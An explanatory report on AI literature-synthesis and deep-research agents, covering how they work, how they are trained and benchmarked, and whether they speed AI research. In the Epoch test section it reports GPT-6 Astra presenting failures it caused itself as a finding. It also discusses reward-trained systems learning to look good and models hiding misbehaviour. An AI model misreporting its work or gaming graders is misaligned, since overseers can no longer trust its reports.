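# AI literature-synthesis tools and the speed of AI research

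## What the tools are and why their use in AI research is a concern

AI literature-synthesis tools search for published research, read what they find and write an answer, a table or a report with citations. Each one runs on a large language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce and summarise writing. Scientists in many fields use the tools for research synthesis, which means finding, comparing and summarising existing work on a question. Some also suggest new hypotheses. Others are parts of AI agents, systems that take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, and some of these agents also run experiments.

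A program that helps a biologist survey the work on an enzyme can help a machine-learning researcher survey the work on a training method. Tools meant for understanding science may therefore also speed up the development of more capable AI. How much that matters depends on what AI research consists of and which parts of it the tools help with.

### The research cycle

Machine-learning research is a loop. A researcher chooses a problem, reads what others have tried, forms a hypothesis, writes code to test it, runs the experiment, interprets the result and reports it. The result often suggests the next problem. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers about this work for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. The interviewees moved back and forth between the steps. A bug in the code or a strange result would start a smaller loop within the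 larger one, with its own hypothesis and test.

| Step | What the researcher does | Where the tools enter |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Decides which question is worth the time and the computing power | Idea-generation tools suggest or rank candidates |
| Read | Finds and compares earlier work | Synthesis tools do most of their work here |
| Form a hypothesis | Turns a hunch into a claim that an experiment can test | Idea-generation tools draft hypotheses, often from retrieved papers |
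| Write code | Builds the experiment and the dataset, then hunts for errors | Coding agents; a literature search can supply methods to try |
| Run experiments | Launches the jobs and watches for failures | Coding agents |
| Interpret | Judges whether the results support the hypothesis | Synthesis tools find published results for comparison |
| Report | Writes a paper or an internal memo | Synthesis tools supply citations and summaries of related work |

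Researchers who have listed these steps disagree on how prominent reading should be. Seven of Owen's eight interviewees mentioned studying other people's work, typically in a literature review early in a project, but he left it out of his main diagram of the cycle. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists four activities (finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing results), and reading is not one of them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts more than sixty tasks into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and puts the study of outside work under analysis. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, makes literature review a full stage, the second of eight, after idea generation.

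The lists probably differ because they describe different people's work. Epoch AI had in mind a frontier laboratory, a company that trains models at or near the current best, where much of the labour goes into code and large training runs. Kong and colleagues describe academic research, in which every paper has to explain how it differs from earlier ones.

All eight of Owen's interviewees described engineering and debugging as slow. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses were extremely important, though these took little time. So a tool that only shortens reading saves few hours, but one that leads a researcher to a better problem could matter far more than the time it saves.

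### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same at lower cost. For example, one of the test tasks Owen showed his interviewees is to replace an existing model's attention mechanism (the part that relates each word of a text to the others) with a sparse version that skips most of the comparisons, then retrain and evaluate the model. If it works, the model handles the same text with less computation.

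Safety research is work to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. It includes building safeguards that stop a model from helping someone make a chemical weapon.

Some work is both safety and capabilities research. Chan and colleagues give the example of making systems follow their users' instructions. They count this as safety research because nobody can rely on a system for defensive purposes until it does what its operators ask. Following instructions well also makes a model a better product and coding assistant, so the same result counts as progress in capabilities. The two terms classify work by its aim, but people with different aims can use the findings. Elicit, the first widely known literature-synthesis tool, is an example of this.

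### From Elicit to coding agents

Ought, a non-profit laboratory, built Elicit with AI alignment in mind, the goal of making AI systems act as people intend. According to Elicit, the work began in 2018 with an approach called factored cognition, which replaces one opaque model with separate steps for search, screening, extraction and reporting, so that people can check each step. Ought argued that this was safer in the long run because a person can supervise a chain of understandable steps, whereas a system that learns only from whether its final results look good may find ways to make them look good without being good. The founders hoped that a useful research assistant would also be a working example of a safer way to build powerful AI.

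Elicit grew quickly. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, recalls that OpenAI listed it among its first partner applications in December 2021, when Elicit ran on GPT-3. Ought reported about 1,500 monthly users for that year. In September 2023, Ought's board sold the intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and most of the staff moved there. Ought (2023) explained that the new company could raise money and grow in ways the non-profit could not, and that it had already raised $9 million. In its own announcement, Elicit claimed more than 200,000 monthly users, including some at OpenAI, and listed Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, among its investors.

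Within about two years Elicit, a tool from the safety community, had users inside a frontier laboratory. The announcement does not show that the tool sped up anything there, and Elicit has since turned largely towards medicine. By October 2026 it let users search 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials. The customers it described that summer were a venture fund, a life-sciences investor, a healthcare agency and an engineering student.

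Large technology companies brought the idea to the general public. Google released Deep Research in its Gemini assistant on 11 December 2024. Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, described a system that drew up a research plan for the user to revise or approve, spent a few minutes on successive searches and returned a report with links. OpenAI released its own deep research on 2 February 2025, and Perplexity and Grok versions came out the same month. The general term is now deep-research agent, which is an AI system that plans searches, reads many sources, revises its plan and writes a cited report. OpenAI said in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that its product usually ran for 5 to 30 minutes, and claimed that this replaced many hours of human work. It called the ability to synthesise knowledge "a prerequisite for creating new knowledge" and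 described the launch as a significant step towards artificial general intelligence that could produce novel science.

By 2026, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which were first sold for writing software, could look up papers, act on them and test the results within a single task. *Research-Driven Agents* (Kim, 2026) describes how the team behind SkyPilot, a tool for running jobs on rented computers, had a coding agent work on llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary processors. The agent read research papers and studied competing versions of the program before changing any code. After about three hours on four rented machines, at a cost of $29, it had found five improvements that together made text generation 15 percent faster on one common type of processor and 5 percent faster on another. A summary on daily.dev, a site for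 software developers, puts the number of experiments at more than thirty. The team found that the agent's hypotheses were shallow when it had only the source code to go on. This is a vendor's account of one project, but the work is clearly capabilities research, and reading papers helped.

### Informing, proposing and executing

Discussions of "AI for research" often run together three things that differ in what they leave for a person to do.

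- An informing tool tells someone what is already known. Gemini Deep Research at its launch is a clean case: the user asked the question, approved the plan, read the report and decided what, if anything, to do about it.
- A proposing tool produces a new hypothesis or a plan for an experiment. Kong and colleagues describe one called Spark, which retrieves papers, generates ideas from them and scores the ideas with a second model that learned from 600,000 peer reviews. Someone still has to pick an idea and carry it out.
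- An executing agent also writes the code and runs the experiments. The AI Scientist, an early example from August 2024, went from idea to finished paper for roughly $15. A later system called FARS ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers.

These categories are easy to confuse. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines such agents by their ability to gather and analyse information, but its table of examples lists the Gemini and OpenAI products alongside The AI Scientist, which runs experiments. The confusion matters because we can learn little about one kind of tool from evidence about another. Five million people using a literature search engine would not show that AI systems can do research, nor would a hundred machine-written papers show that reading tools make human researchers faster.

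In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code carry out the whole research cycle with only light guidance, and caution that producing a complete paper is different from producing a good one. In *AutoResearch*, Kumar, Ali and colleagues (2026) observe that automated research agents often fail to verify their own experiments. Based on evidence up to June 2026, Kong and colleagues judged that no fully autonomous system consistently met the acceptance standards of major conferences and journals.

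But the boundary between the three is blurring from both sides. In July 2026 Elicit opened its search, report and review functions to other companies' agents through a programming interface and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. In Elicit's example, an engineering student has a coding agent query Elicit whenever he highlights a claim in a draft, and the agent inserts the citations. Elicit (2026) then moved its paper search and data extraction inside an agent that can repeat the work on a schedule. OpenAI had offered deep research within a general ChatGPT agent since July 2025. Meanwhile, coding agents began reading the literature before starting work.

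Whether a program provides information or carries out tasks therefore depends increasingly on how people set it up. Epoch AI's inventory includes a scale of AI's contribution to a task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). Occasional lookups and brainstorming rate a 1, while an agent that completes most of a task under human supervision rates a 4. Both could use the same search engine.

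### The concern and the reply

AI research differs from other fields in that its product can improve its own tools. Better models make better research assistants, which AI researchers use to build better models, and this cycle speeds up as the assistants take over more of the work. Dangerous abilities, such as competent help with weapons of mass destruction, would then arrive sooner. Safety research might speed up as well, but Chan and colleagues think it may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, since a model that hides its misbehaviour can look like a success. Even if safety research sped up by as much, legislatures and regulators would not, and they would have fewer years to respond. On this view, people who set out to improve human understanding may have shortened the time to dangerous AI. A reader raised this concern in response to Ought's own account of Elicit, and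 Ought replied that it expected the tool to reduce the risk on balance.

There is an equally strong case that these tools favor safety research. Much safety work consists of argument and of comparing scattered findings, which is where a tool that reads well should help most, while a capabilities team whose experiments are waiting for processors gains little from a faster literature review. Researchers can also use the time they save to check what AI systems do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI made the same point about fully automated research, since an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but it added that nobody can assume safety will keep pace. Or reading may be too small a part of AI research for the tools to matter, since researchers would still have to write code and fix bugs even if reading took no time. When OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers'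 coding agents by type of work, research and infrastructure code dominated in January 2026, and high-level planning was still a minimal share in August.

These two replies are in tension. If reading is too small a part of research for faster reading to speed up capabilities work, faster reading cannot do much for safety work either, unless safety researchers spend a larger share of their time reading. Chan and colleagues note that it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and others. The argument that reading is a small part of research is also strongest against informing tools. An agent that searches the literature and then writes and debugs the code also saves the engineering hours that Owen's interviewees found so long.

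## How an agent turns a research question into a cited report

A deep-research agent is a language model inside an ordinary computer program. The model can only produce text, so the program scans that text for requests, such as a search query or the address of a page to open, carries them out, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes this as a loop of thought, action and observation that repeats until it reaches a stopping condition. Earlier systems for answering questions from documents usually ran a fixed sequence once, fetching passages that matched the question and writing an answer from them. A deep-research agent can change its next search based on what it has just read, the difference that Huang and colleagues stress.

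Suppose a machine-learning researcher asks which methods cut the memory cost of attention, and under what conditions. While a model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token of the text so far (a token is a word or part of a word), so that it does not have to compute them again. The size of this store, the key-value cache, is

2 × layers × attention heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

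where the heads are copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side. A model with 32 layers, 32 heads and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes per number, needs about half a megabyte for each token, or 52 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. If every four heads share one key and one value, as in grouped-query attention, the cache shrinks to 13 gigabytes. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 saves just as much. But a developer has to build shared heads into the model's training, whereas anyone can compress the cache of a finished model, at some risk to its accuracy. The researcher needs these conditions as much as the list of methods, and they are scattered over many papers.

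### From the question to the sources

The agent starts with a plan. It might ask the user whether the question concerns training a model or running one, then divide the work by method: sharing keys and values, compressing them, discarding old ones, skipping some comparisons. For each method it would note what to find out, such as the memory saved, the accuracy lost and the length of text in the test. A plan written from the model's memory alone would miss recent methods. Meituan's LongCat team (2026), in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, describe planners that briefly search and read before they propose anything. (Meituan is a Chinese delivery company that also trains language models.)

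Next the agent turns each part of the plan into queries. Authors use different words for the same thing, so a search for "attention memory" would miss papers that use only the term "cache quantisation". *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* (Tay, August 2025) describes how the better academic tools handle this by combining keyword search, search by meaning and citation chasing, which follows the references in a relevant paper and the later papers that cite it. A language model judges how relevant each result is, and the tool searches again. Tay regards this repeated search as the real breakthrough, more than the written report, and says it consistently finds more of the right papers than a single search by meaning.

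Agents reach their sources in two main ways. Some query a search service or database through a programming interface, which is fast. According to Huang and colleagues, Gemini's agent uses the interfaces of Google Search and arXiv, the website where most machine-learning papers first appear, and covers hundreds to thousands of pages. Other agents operate a web browser, clicking and scrolling as a person would, which is much slower but can reach pages that no interface offers. Academic tools such as Undermind and Elicit mostly search their own indexes of papers.

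The agent then reads the papers, and how much of each one it reads matters a great deal. An abstract may report that a method cuts memory use by three quarters, while a table in the appendix shows that accuracy held only for short texts. If several papers report that a compressed cache makes models lose details from early in a document, the agent should add a question about this to its plan and search again.

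Nobody has a complete list of the relevant papers, so the agent cannot check whether it has found them all. It stops when it runs out of time or steps, when new searches find few new papers, or when the model produces a final answer instead of another request. Some academic tools now show how many searches they ran and how many new papers each one added, so a user can see whether searches were still finding new papers when the agent stopped.

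Citations come last, and a simple method works well. In the version Tay describes, the database gives every passage a unique code, and the model sees the code along with the text. When the model writes that 4-bit storage cuts the cache by three quarters, it adds only the code. Ordinary software, without a language model, then replaces the code with the full reference. If the model makes up a code, the software flags it because it has no match. This almost always prevents invented references, but the cited paper may still not support the sentence. Tay calls a citation source-faithful when the source contains the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

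General web agents have a harder job because pages move, links break and there is no fixed list to check against. In 2025 Tay found the OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity products extremely prone to inventing references, while the best academic tools almost never did. He wrote most of that comparison before GPT-5, so it is weak evidence about the general products of late 2026.

### Several agents sharing the reading

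A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. On a broad question, the pages it has read, its notes and its draft soon fill that space, and if the program condenses them, it may drop a detail that matters later. The LongCat team describes two more problems with using a single agent: its early findings can narrow its later searches, and each time it rewrites the whole report, it regenerates passages that were already fine.

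In their system, three planners work separately, a fourth model merges the plans, a critic looks for gaps and a reviser fills them. Researcher agents then work in parallel, each receiving the whole plan and one section to investigate and write. An editor reads the assembled draft and decides which section should keep any repeated material, and other agents make the changes section by section. For the attention question, one researcher might cover compression while another covered shared heads. If both described the same benchmark, the editor would choose which section kept it.

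The plan stays fixed once the researchers start, so a discovery in one section cannot change the others. The team traced one report, on portfolio management, from start to finish. The critic noticed that the plan had left out a paper on choosing investments directly from data, and the finished report covered that paper. The report still missed two topics that the benchmark required, and it referred to a section number that did not appear in its headings.

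The team also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The full version averaged 63.9 on two benchmarks, explained below. It scored 59.6 with a single planner and no critic, 62.1 with one researcher for the whole report, and 63.3 without the editors, so planning mattered most and editing hardly at all. More planning helped only up to a point. Merging three plans raised the report score on a smaller set of questions from 81.7 to 85.1, but two further rounds of criticism left it at 84.9. These differences are small and come from questions the team had already used during development, so they are a rough guide at best.

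The program around the model had a larger effect. The previous LongCat model averaged 47.0 across three benchmarks when it ran in a simple loop and then wrote its report directly. The same model scored 58.1 in the new multi-agent system, and a newer model scored 62.1 in that system. Reorganising the work added about eleven points and upgrading the model added four, so a developer can improve such a tool considerably without training a new model.

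All this reading takes computing power. The LongCat team warn that giving every editor the full draft can use a lot of it, but they give no total. The best-documented figure is for FARS, a system that also runs experiments. According to Kong and colleagues, it used 11.4 billion tokens to produce its 100 papers, or 114 million per paper. A finished paper contains perhaps twenty thousand tokens, so nearly all of the total went to intermediate work. An agent that only reads and summarises should need far less.

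### How developers train the agents

A general language model can run the loop if its instructions describe the steps, and Tay has the impression that most academic tools rely on hand-designed workflows. OpenAI trained its agent for the task, and the OpenAI documentation cited by the LongCat team describes reinforcement learning on web-browsing tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely.

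Training a research agent requires tasks that are hard to do but easy to grade. Questions with one obscure answer work well because the model may have to follow clues across several websites to find it, but a program can check it immediately. A report on attention methods has no single correct answer, so for tasks like this OpenAI used rubrics, which list what a good report should contain. DR Tulu, an open system, revises its rubrics during training as the model improves and finds new evidence.

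Writing thousands of such tasks by hand would be slow, so developers generate them automatically. The LongCat team start from a published review article or a prepared collection of sources and draw both a question and a rubric from it. For tasks built from an article, the program removes that article from the search results and checks whether other pages support each required fact. It then keeps, revises or drops the fact, because a question that only the hidden article can answer would teach the model nothing useful. Other checks screen for questions that give away their own answers.

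A teacher model then works through the accepted questions, and the program records every plan, search, retrieved page, draft and edit. Developers call such a record a trajectory. The team filters out broken records and uses the remaining trajectories to train another model to do the same work.

The LongCat team also use these data from the literature tool, alongside other data, to train the company's general-purpose models. Tools for understanding research may therefore also advance AI capabilities, but the team did not measure how much these data contributed.

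Training against rubrics also raises Ought's concern about systems that learn to look good. If a second model grades the reports, the first may learn to write confident prose with citations that nobody checks. The separate plans and drafts in a system like LongCat at least give people something to inspect along the way.

### How accurate the reports are

In August 2025, Tay interpreted several studies as showing that, with the best deep-research tools, the cited source supported at most about 80 percent of cited claims. At 80 percent, a report with 50 cited claims would have about ten that their sources do not support. He also cites OpenAI's own figures for ordinary ChatGPT use, where errors fell from over 20 percent before GPT-5 to about 5 percent with it. Those figures count false statements rather than unsupported citations, so they do not show that citation accuracy improved as much.

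In a more recent comparison, from 2026, the LongCat team tested its own system against the deep-research products of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on three public benchmarks and one of its own. OpenAI's product ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 5, and Google's on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is from Google's lighter line of models.

| Measure | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
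| DeepResearchBench, overall | 50.2 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 55.3 |
| DeepResearchBench II, information recall | 41.8 | 42.0 | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| DeepResearchBench II, analysis | 51.3 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 60.7 |
| DeepResearchBench II, overall | 46.7 | 47.2 | 48.2 | 51.4 |
| ResearchRubrics, citation quality | 32.7 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 65.0 |
| ResearchRubrics, overall | 64.9 | 74.2 | 72.9 | 79.8 |
| Meituan's own benchmark, overall | 42.5 | 76.6 | 61.4 | 76.0 |

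DeepResearchBench compares reports on 100 doctoral-level tasks with reference reports that Gemini's agent wrote in April 2025. The score is 100 × T / (T + R), where T is the mark for the new report and R the mark for the reference. A score of 50 means the two are equally good, and 55.3 means the new report earned about 24 percent more marks. By this measure, the products had improved only modestly on the April 2025 reports, and Gemini's had hardly improved at all, though the lighter model may explain that.

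DeepResearchBench II comes closer to measuring whether an agent found what it should have. Its creators broke expert-written articles into 9,430 requirements across 132 tasks, which took more than 400 hours of expert review. A report passes a requirement only if it contains that fact or inference, and it loses a point if it supports the fact by citing the original article. The four systems included between 42 and 46 percent of the required facts. An expert's article reflects one person's choice of what to include, so the systems did not necessarily miss over half of the relevant papers. Still, a researcher who relied on one of these reports for the attention question could expect it to omit much that a specialist would have included.

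ResearchRubrics uses 2,593 expert-written criteria for 101 requests and subtracts marks for some faults. No system earned much more than two thirds of the available marks for citation quality, and LongCat scored highest overall but not on citations.

Meituan has an obvious interest in these results, although it published a narrow loss to ChatGPT on its own benchmark. Language models from OpenAI and Google scored the reports on the public benchmarks, and the LongCat team acknowledges that such models can judge the same text differently. The team does not claim that the differences are statistically significant, and a lead of 0.3 points over ChatGPT on DeepResearchBench is too small to mean anything. DeepResearchBench also tests whether cited pages support the sentences that cite them, which is the most useful thing to know about a cited report, but the team did not publish results for that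 test. Peer review is not much help either, since Yu notes that most publications on deep research are preprints that nobody has rigorously reviewed.

### Tests on real research work

Epoch AI tested six general AI models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The staff marked the results as they would a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for changes.

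For research, an agent's mistakes matter more than its average performance. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models under test. A literature agent could make a similar mistake by treating a method's poor result in a badly designed test as a weakness of the method. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

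Epoch's average covers charts and code as well as writing, so it is only indirect evidence about literature synthesis. It also excludes a basic chart-making task that the team dropped because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Epoch now partly automates that work. Newer models did not change the overall conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others in November and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

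Tay would not paste one of these reports into a paper, partly because of the errors and partly because a literature review has to argue for the author's own question. He thinks the tools are good for getting oriented in an unfamiliar field by learning who the main groups are, which papers everyone cites, and what to read first. A few wrong sentences do less harm there, provided the reader goes on to read the papers. But newcomers to a field are the least able to spot a mistake, and some will not read further.

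### What the agent cannot read

However well an agent reads, it is limited to what people have published, and researchers publish their successes more readily than their failures. A team that tries discarding old entries from a model's cache, and finds that the model then loses track of the start of a document, will often move on without writing about it. The agent then finds only the papers in which the idea worked, and its report makes the method look safer than it is. More searching does not help, because the failures were never published.

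Other knowledge exists only in code. A paper may describe compressing the cache to 4 bits but omit that the first few layers must stay at full precision for the method to work. An agent that searches only papers will miss this detail. A coding agent can open the repository, as the one that improved llama.cpp did when it studied competing versions of the program.

Companies also know things they do not publish. A frontier laboratory that serves millions of users learns which memory savings hold up under heavy use, and it has commercial reasons not to publish this. Tools can miss published work too. Tay points out that Undermind's index has gaps in its coverage of monographs and textbooks, and a tool may see only the abstract of a paywalled paper.

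### Machine-written papers in the literature

The tools also depend on the quality of the literature they search, some of which is now written by AI systems. Kong and colleagues conclude that AI can produce plausible research papers faster than it can show that they are correct, and that fluent manuscripts can hide unsupported claims. Generating such papers costs very little.

Review articles are especially easy to generate because they need no experiments. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer-science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Its moderators were receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and they said most were little more than annotated bibliographies. The rule keeps out many weak surveys, but it also delays good ones, and machine learning moves so fast that these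 may be out of date by the time a journal accepts them. The rule does not apply to ordinary research papers.

Invented references have passed peer review as well. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding more than 100 of them in about 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Those papers were about 1% of the ones it checked. GPTZero profits from such findings, and a false reference does not make a paper's experiments wrong. But reviewers had read and approved these papers, so peer review does not prove that anyone checked the citations.

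An invented reference does little direct harm to a tool that checks its citations against a database, because the tool finds no matching paper. Real papers with false or empty content are worse, since they are in the database and pass the check. They can also distort rankings. Undermind identifies the foundational papers on a topic by counting which ones the relevant papers cite most. If many of the relevant papers are machine-written and cite whatever an AI tool retrieved, the count partly measures what earlier tools tended to retrieve.

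Poor surveys could also get into training, since LongCat builds some of its practice questions from review articles. Requiring other pages to confirm each fact offers some protection, unless those pages repeat the same mistake.

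## Whether reading the literature limits the pace of AI research

Even a tool that found every relevant paper and never misreported one would speed up AI research only if reading limits the pace of the research. The best evidence comes from three sets of interviews with AI researchers, although the interviewers mostly wanted to know what would happen if AI systems took over the work.

### What researchers say slows them down

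Owen's 2024 interviews go into the most detail about daily work. Three of his eight participants worked at large industry laboratories or had recently left one, and the others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up. All of them called engineering and debugging slow. One participant, who had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, thought that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would do the work that filled 60 percent of their time. Another guessed that debugging made up about 70 percent of their coding time. A third thought the experiment-running agent would save only hours or days in a project lasting several months.

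The interviews contain no such figure for reading. The closest is one participant's remark that a new project would start with "a short literature review" to check that the idea was new. Owen also counts reading code and attending talks as study, so reading papers is only part of that category.

Owen calls these estimates approximate and speculative, and suggests measuring researchers' time directly, for example by recording their screens. The interviews also took place before coding agents could handle whole research tasks, and engineering probably takes up less of a researcher's day now than it did in 2024.

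In March 2024, Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). It asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while computing power kept growing at its recent rate. The interviewees guessed that this 900-fold increase in mental labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

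Researchers disagreed about the value of earlier work. One suggested that AI systems could review the entire research literature, which no person can do, and spread ideas quickly among researchers. Another argued that analysing past experiments gives only limited guidance on what to try next. That researcher thought many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get.

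For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom were current or former staff of frontier laboratories. Computing power came up as a possible limit on automated AI research in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the main difficulty was validation, since an AI system can easily produce many ideas but struggles to tell the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student said that most ideas are mediocre, a few are very valuable, and even experts with decades of experience have trouble recognising the valuable ones.

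Participants in Owen's study and in Field and colleagues' study agreed that AI will take over implementation more easily than the choice of what to implement. In all three studies, some participants also expected a shortage of computing power to hold progress back. The studies asked different questions, so how often participants mentioned this shortage means little. Forethought's study, for example, used a scenario with almost unlimited labour, in which little besides computing power could run short.

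Field and colleagues do not list reading as a constraint, and Owen's participants mention it without calling it slow. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people cannot easily notice a paper they never found. A researcher who unknowingly repeats an experiment someone else has already done will tell an interviewer that the week went to coding.

### Counting tasks instead of asking for impressions

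Epoch AI's June 2026 task list could in principle replace such impressions with a count. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to estimate which jobs AI may affect. The first task in O\*NET's entry for computer research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware or software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Three researchers at Epoch therefore wrote their own list of sixty-odd tasks in six phases, using earlier publications and brainstorming.

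They split a task in two whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They divided tasks more finely where the work calls for research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire it. The "run" phase, for instance, is divided into monitoring training runs, keeping the hardware working and serving finished models reliably.

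Each task also has a rating on the scale from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. By these definitions, a search engine that finds papers for a researcher to read would probably rate a 2, and a deep-research agent whose draft the researcher corrects and completes would rate a 3.

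The list's creators call the ratings subjective, and a note on Epoch AI's newsletter states that they speak only for themselves. More importantly for the pace of research, the ratings measure how much of a task AI does, but not how long the task takes or how often other work has to wait for it. The rating for studying outside work could rise from 1 to 5 while research as a whole barely sped up. OpenAI has since used the six phases to classify its coding agents' output, but this gives shares of the agents' text, not of the researchers' time.

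*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web search, includes similar ratings by the team that built the model. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale of AI autonomy. The team settled on level 4 for experimentation and monitoring and for deployment engineering, level 2 for designing model architectures and learning algorithms, and level 3 for the other seven. These ratings are weak evidence because they are one team's opinion of its own work, but they match what Owen's participants expected two years earlier. AI has advanced furthest in running experiments and least in design, where ideas from earlier papers would matter most.

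### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law relates the speed-up of a whole project to the share of its time spent on the steps being sped up. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if many of its steps must run one after another. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, apply the law to AI research, where the steps that people still do become the bottleneck once AI systems have taken over most of the others.

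Take a project that lasts one unit of time, and let p be the share spent on the literature. Everything else takes 1 − p. A tool that makes the literature part k times faster cuts it from p to p/k, so the project now lasts (1 − p) + p/k. The speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). This is the most that even instant reading could achieve.

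Someone who reads for 10 hours of a 40-hour week has p = 25 percent. If a tool makes reading ten times faster, the 10 hours become 1, the same work takes 31 hours, and the speed-up is 40/31, or 1.29. An engineer who reads for 2 hours a week has p = 5 percent, saves 1.8 hours and gets a speed-up of 1.05.

| Share of time spent on the literature | Reading twice as fast | Reading ten times as fast | Instant reading |
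|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 percent | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 25 percent | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50 percent | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |

These shares are assumptions, since there are none in the interviews. Five percent seems plausible for an engineer at a frontier laboratory, 25 percent for a doctoral student starting on a new topic, and 50 percent for someone writing a survey. By comparison, the participant who expected an agent to take over 60 percent of their work could work up to 2.5 times as fast with it.

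The assumption that the tools make reading ten times faster is also generous. In 2025, Tay judged from the evidence that sources failed to support at least a fifth of the cited claims in even the best tools' reports, so a careful researcher has to check them. If a report takes an hour to read and contains 50 cited claims that take three minutes each to check, the 10 hours of reading become 3.5 instead of 1, and the overall speed-up falls from 1.29 to 1.19.

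The share p also changes as other work gets faster. Suppose the engineer's 40 hours consist of 2 hours of reading, 26 of coding and debugging, and 12 of everything else. A coding agent that makes coding and debugging ten times faster shrinks the week's work to 16.6 hours, and reading rises from 5 to 12 percent of it. Making reading ten times faster then speeds up the week's work by a factor of 1.12, compared with 1.05 without the coding agent. Pistillo and colleagues argue more generally that each further step towards full automation brings a greater speed-up than the last. Better coding agents therefore make literature tools more valuable, even if those tools don't improve.

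Applying the law in reverse gives a rough interpretation of the guesses that Forethought collected. If 900 times the labour makes progress only twice as fast, then about half of the time research takes today must be spent on things that labour cannot shorten, such as waiting for experiments. If progress becomes 20 times as fast, that share is only about 5 percent. These figures are crude because the extra labour would also go into designing better experiments, which changes the work itself.

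The law assumes that steps happen one after another, but in research they often overlap. Reading faster during a training run does not produce the result any sooner. To measure the effect on a project's pace, p should be the share of calendar time in which all other work is held up by the reading. That share may be close to zero in the middle of a project, when the team is waiting for processors, and very high in the first few days, before the team knows what others have tried.

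### What a search can save besides reading time

In Amdahl's law the rest of the project is fixed, so however well a team reads, it still writes the same code and runs the same experiments. A search can change that. It may turn up a finished experiment, which the team then need not run, or a known dead end, which the team can avoid. Let q be the share of the remaining work that a search makes unnecessary. The project then lasts

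p/k + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose reading takes 5 percent of a project and a tool makes it ten times faster. If the tool also helps the team avoid a tenth of the remaining work, the whole project goes 1.16 times as fast, and avoiding a fifth makes it 1.31 times as fast. Avoiding a tenth saves 9.5 percent of the project, nearly twice the 5 percent that instant reading would save. An inaccurate report that leads the team into extra work equal to 5 percent of the rest of the project cancels the whole gain from faster reading.

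Faster searches should also lead people to search more often. Suppose finding a published answer would save 190 hours of work. A 10-hour search is worthwhile only if the chance of finding the answer is above about 5 percent. For a one-hour search, a chance of about half a percent is enough. Researchers could then check the literature before small decisions that would never have justified a proper review.

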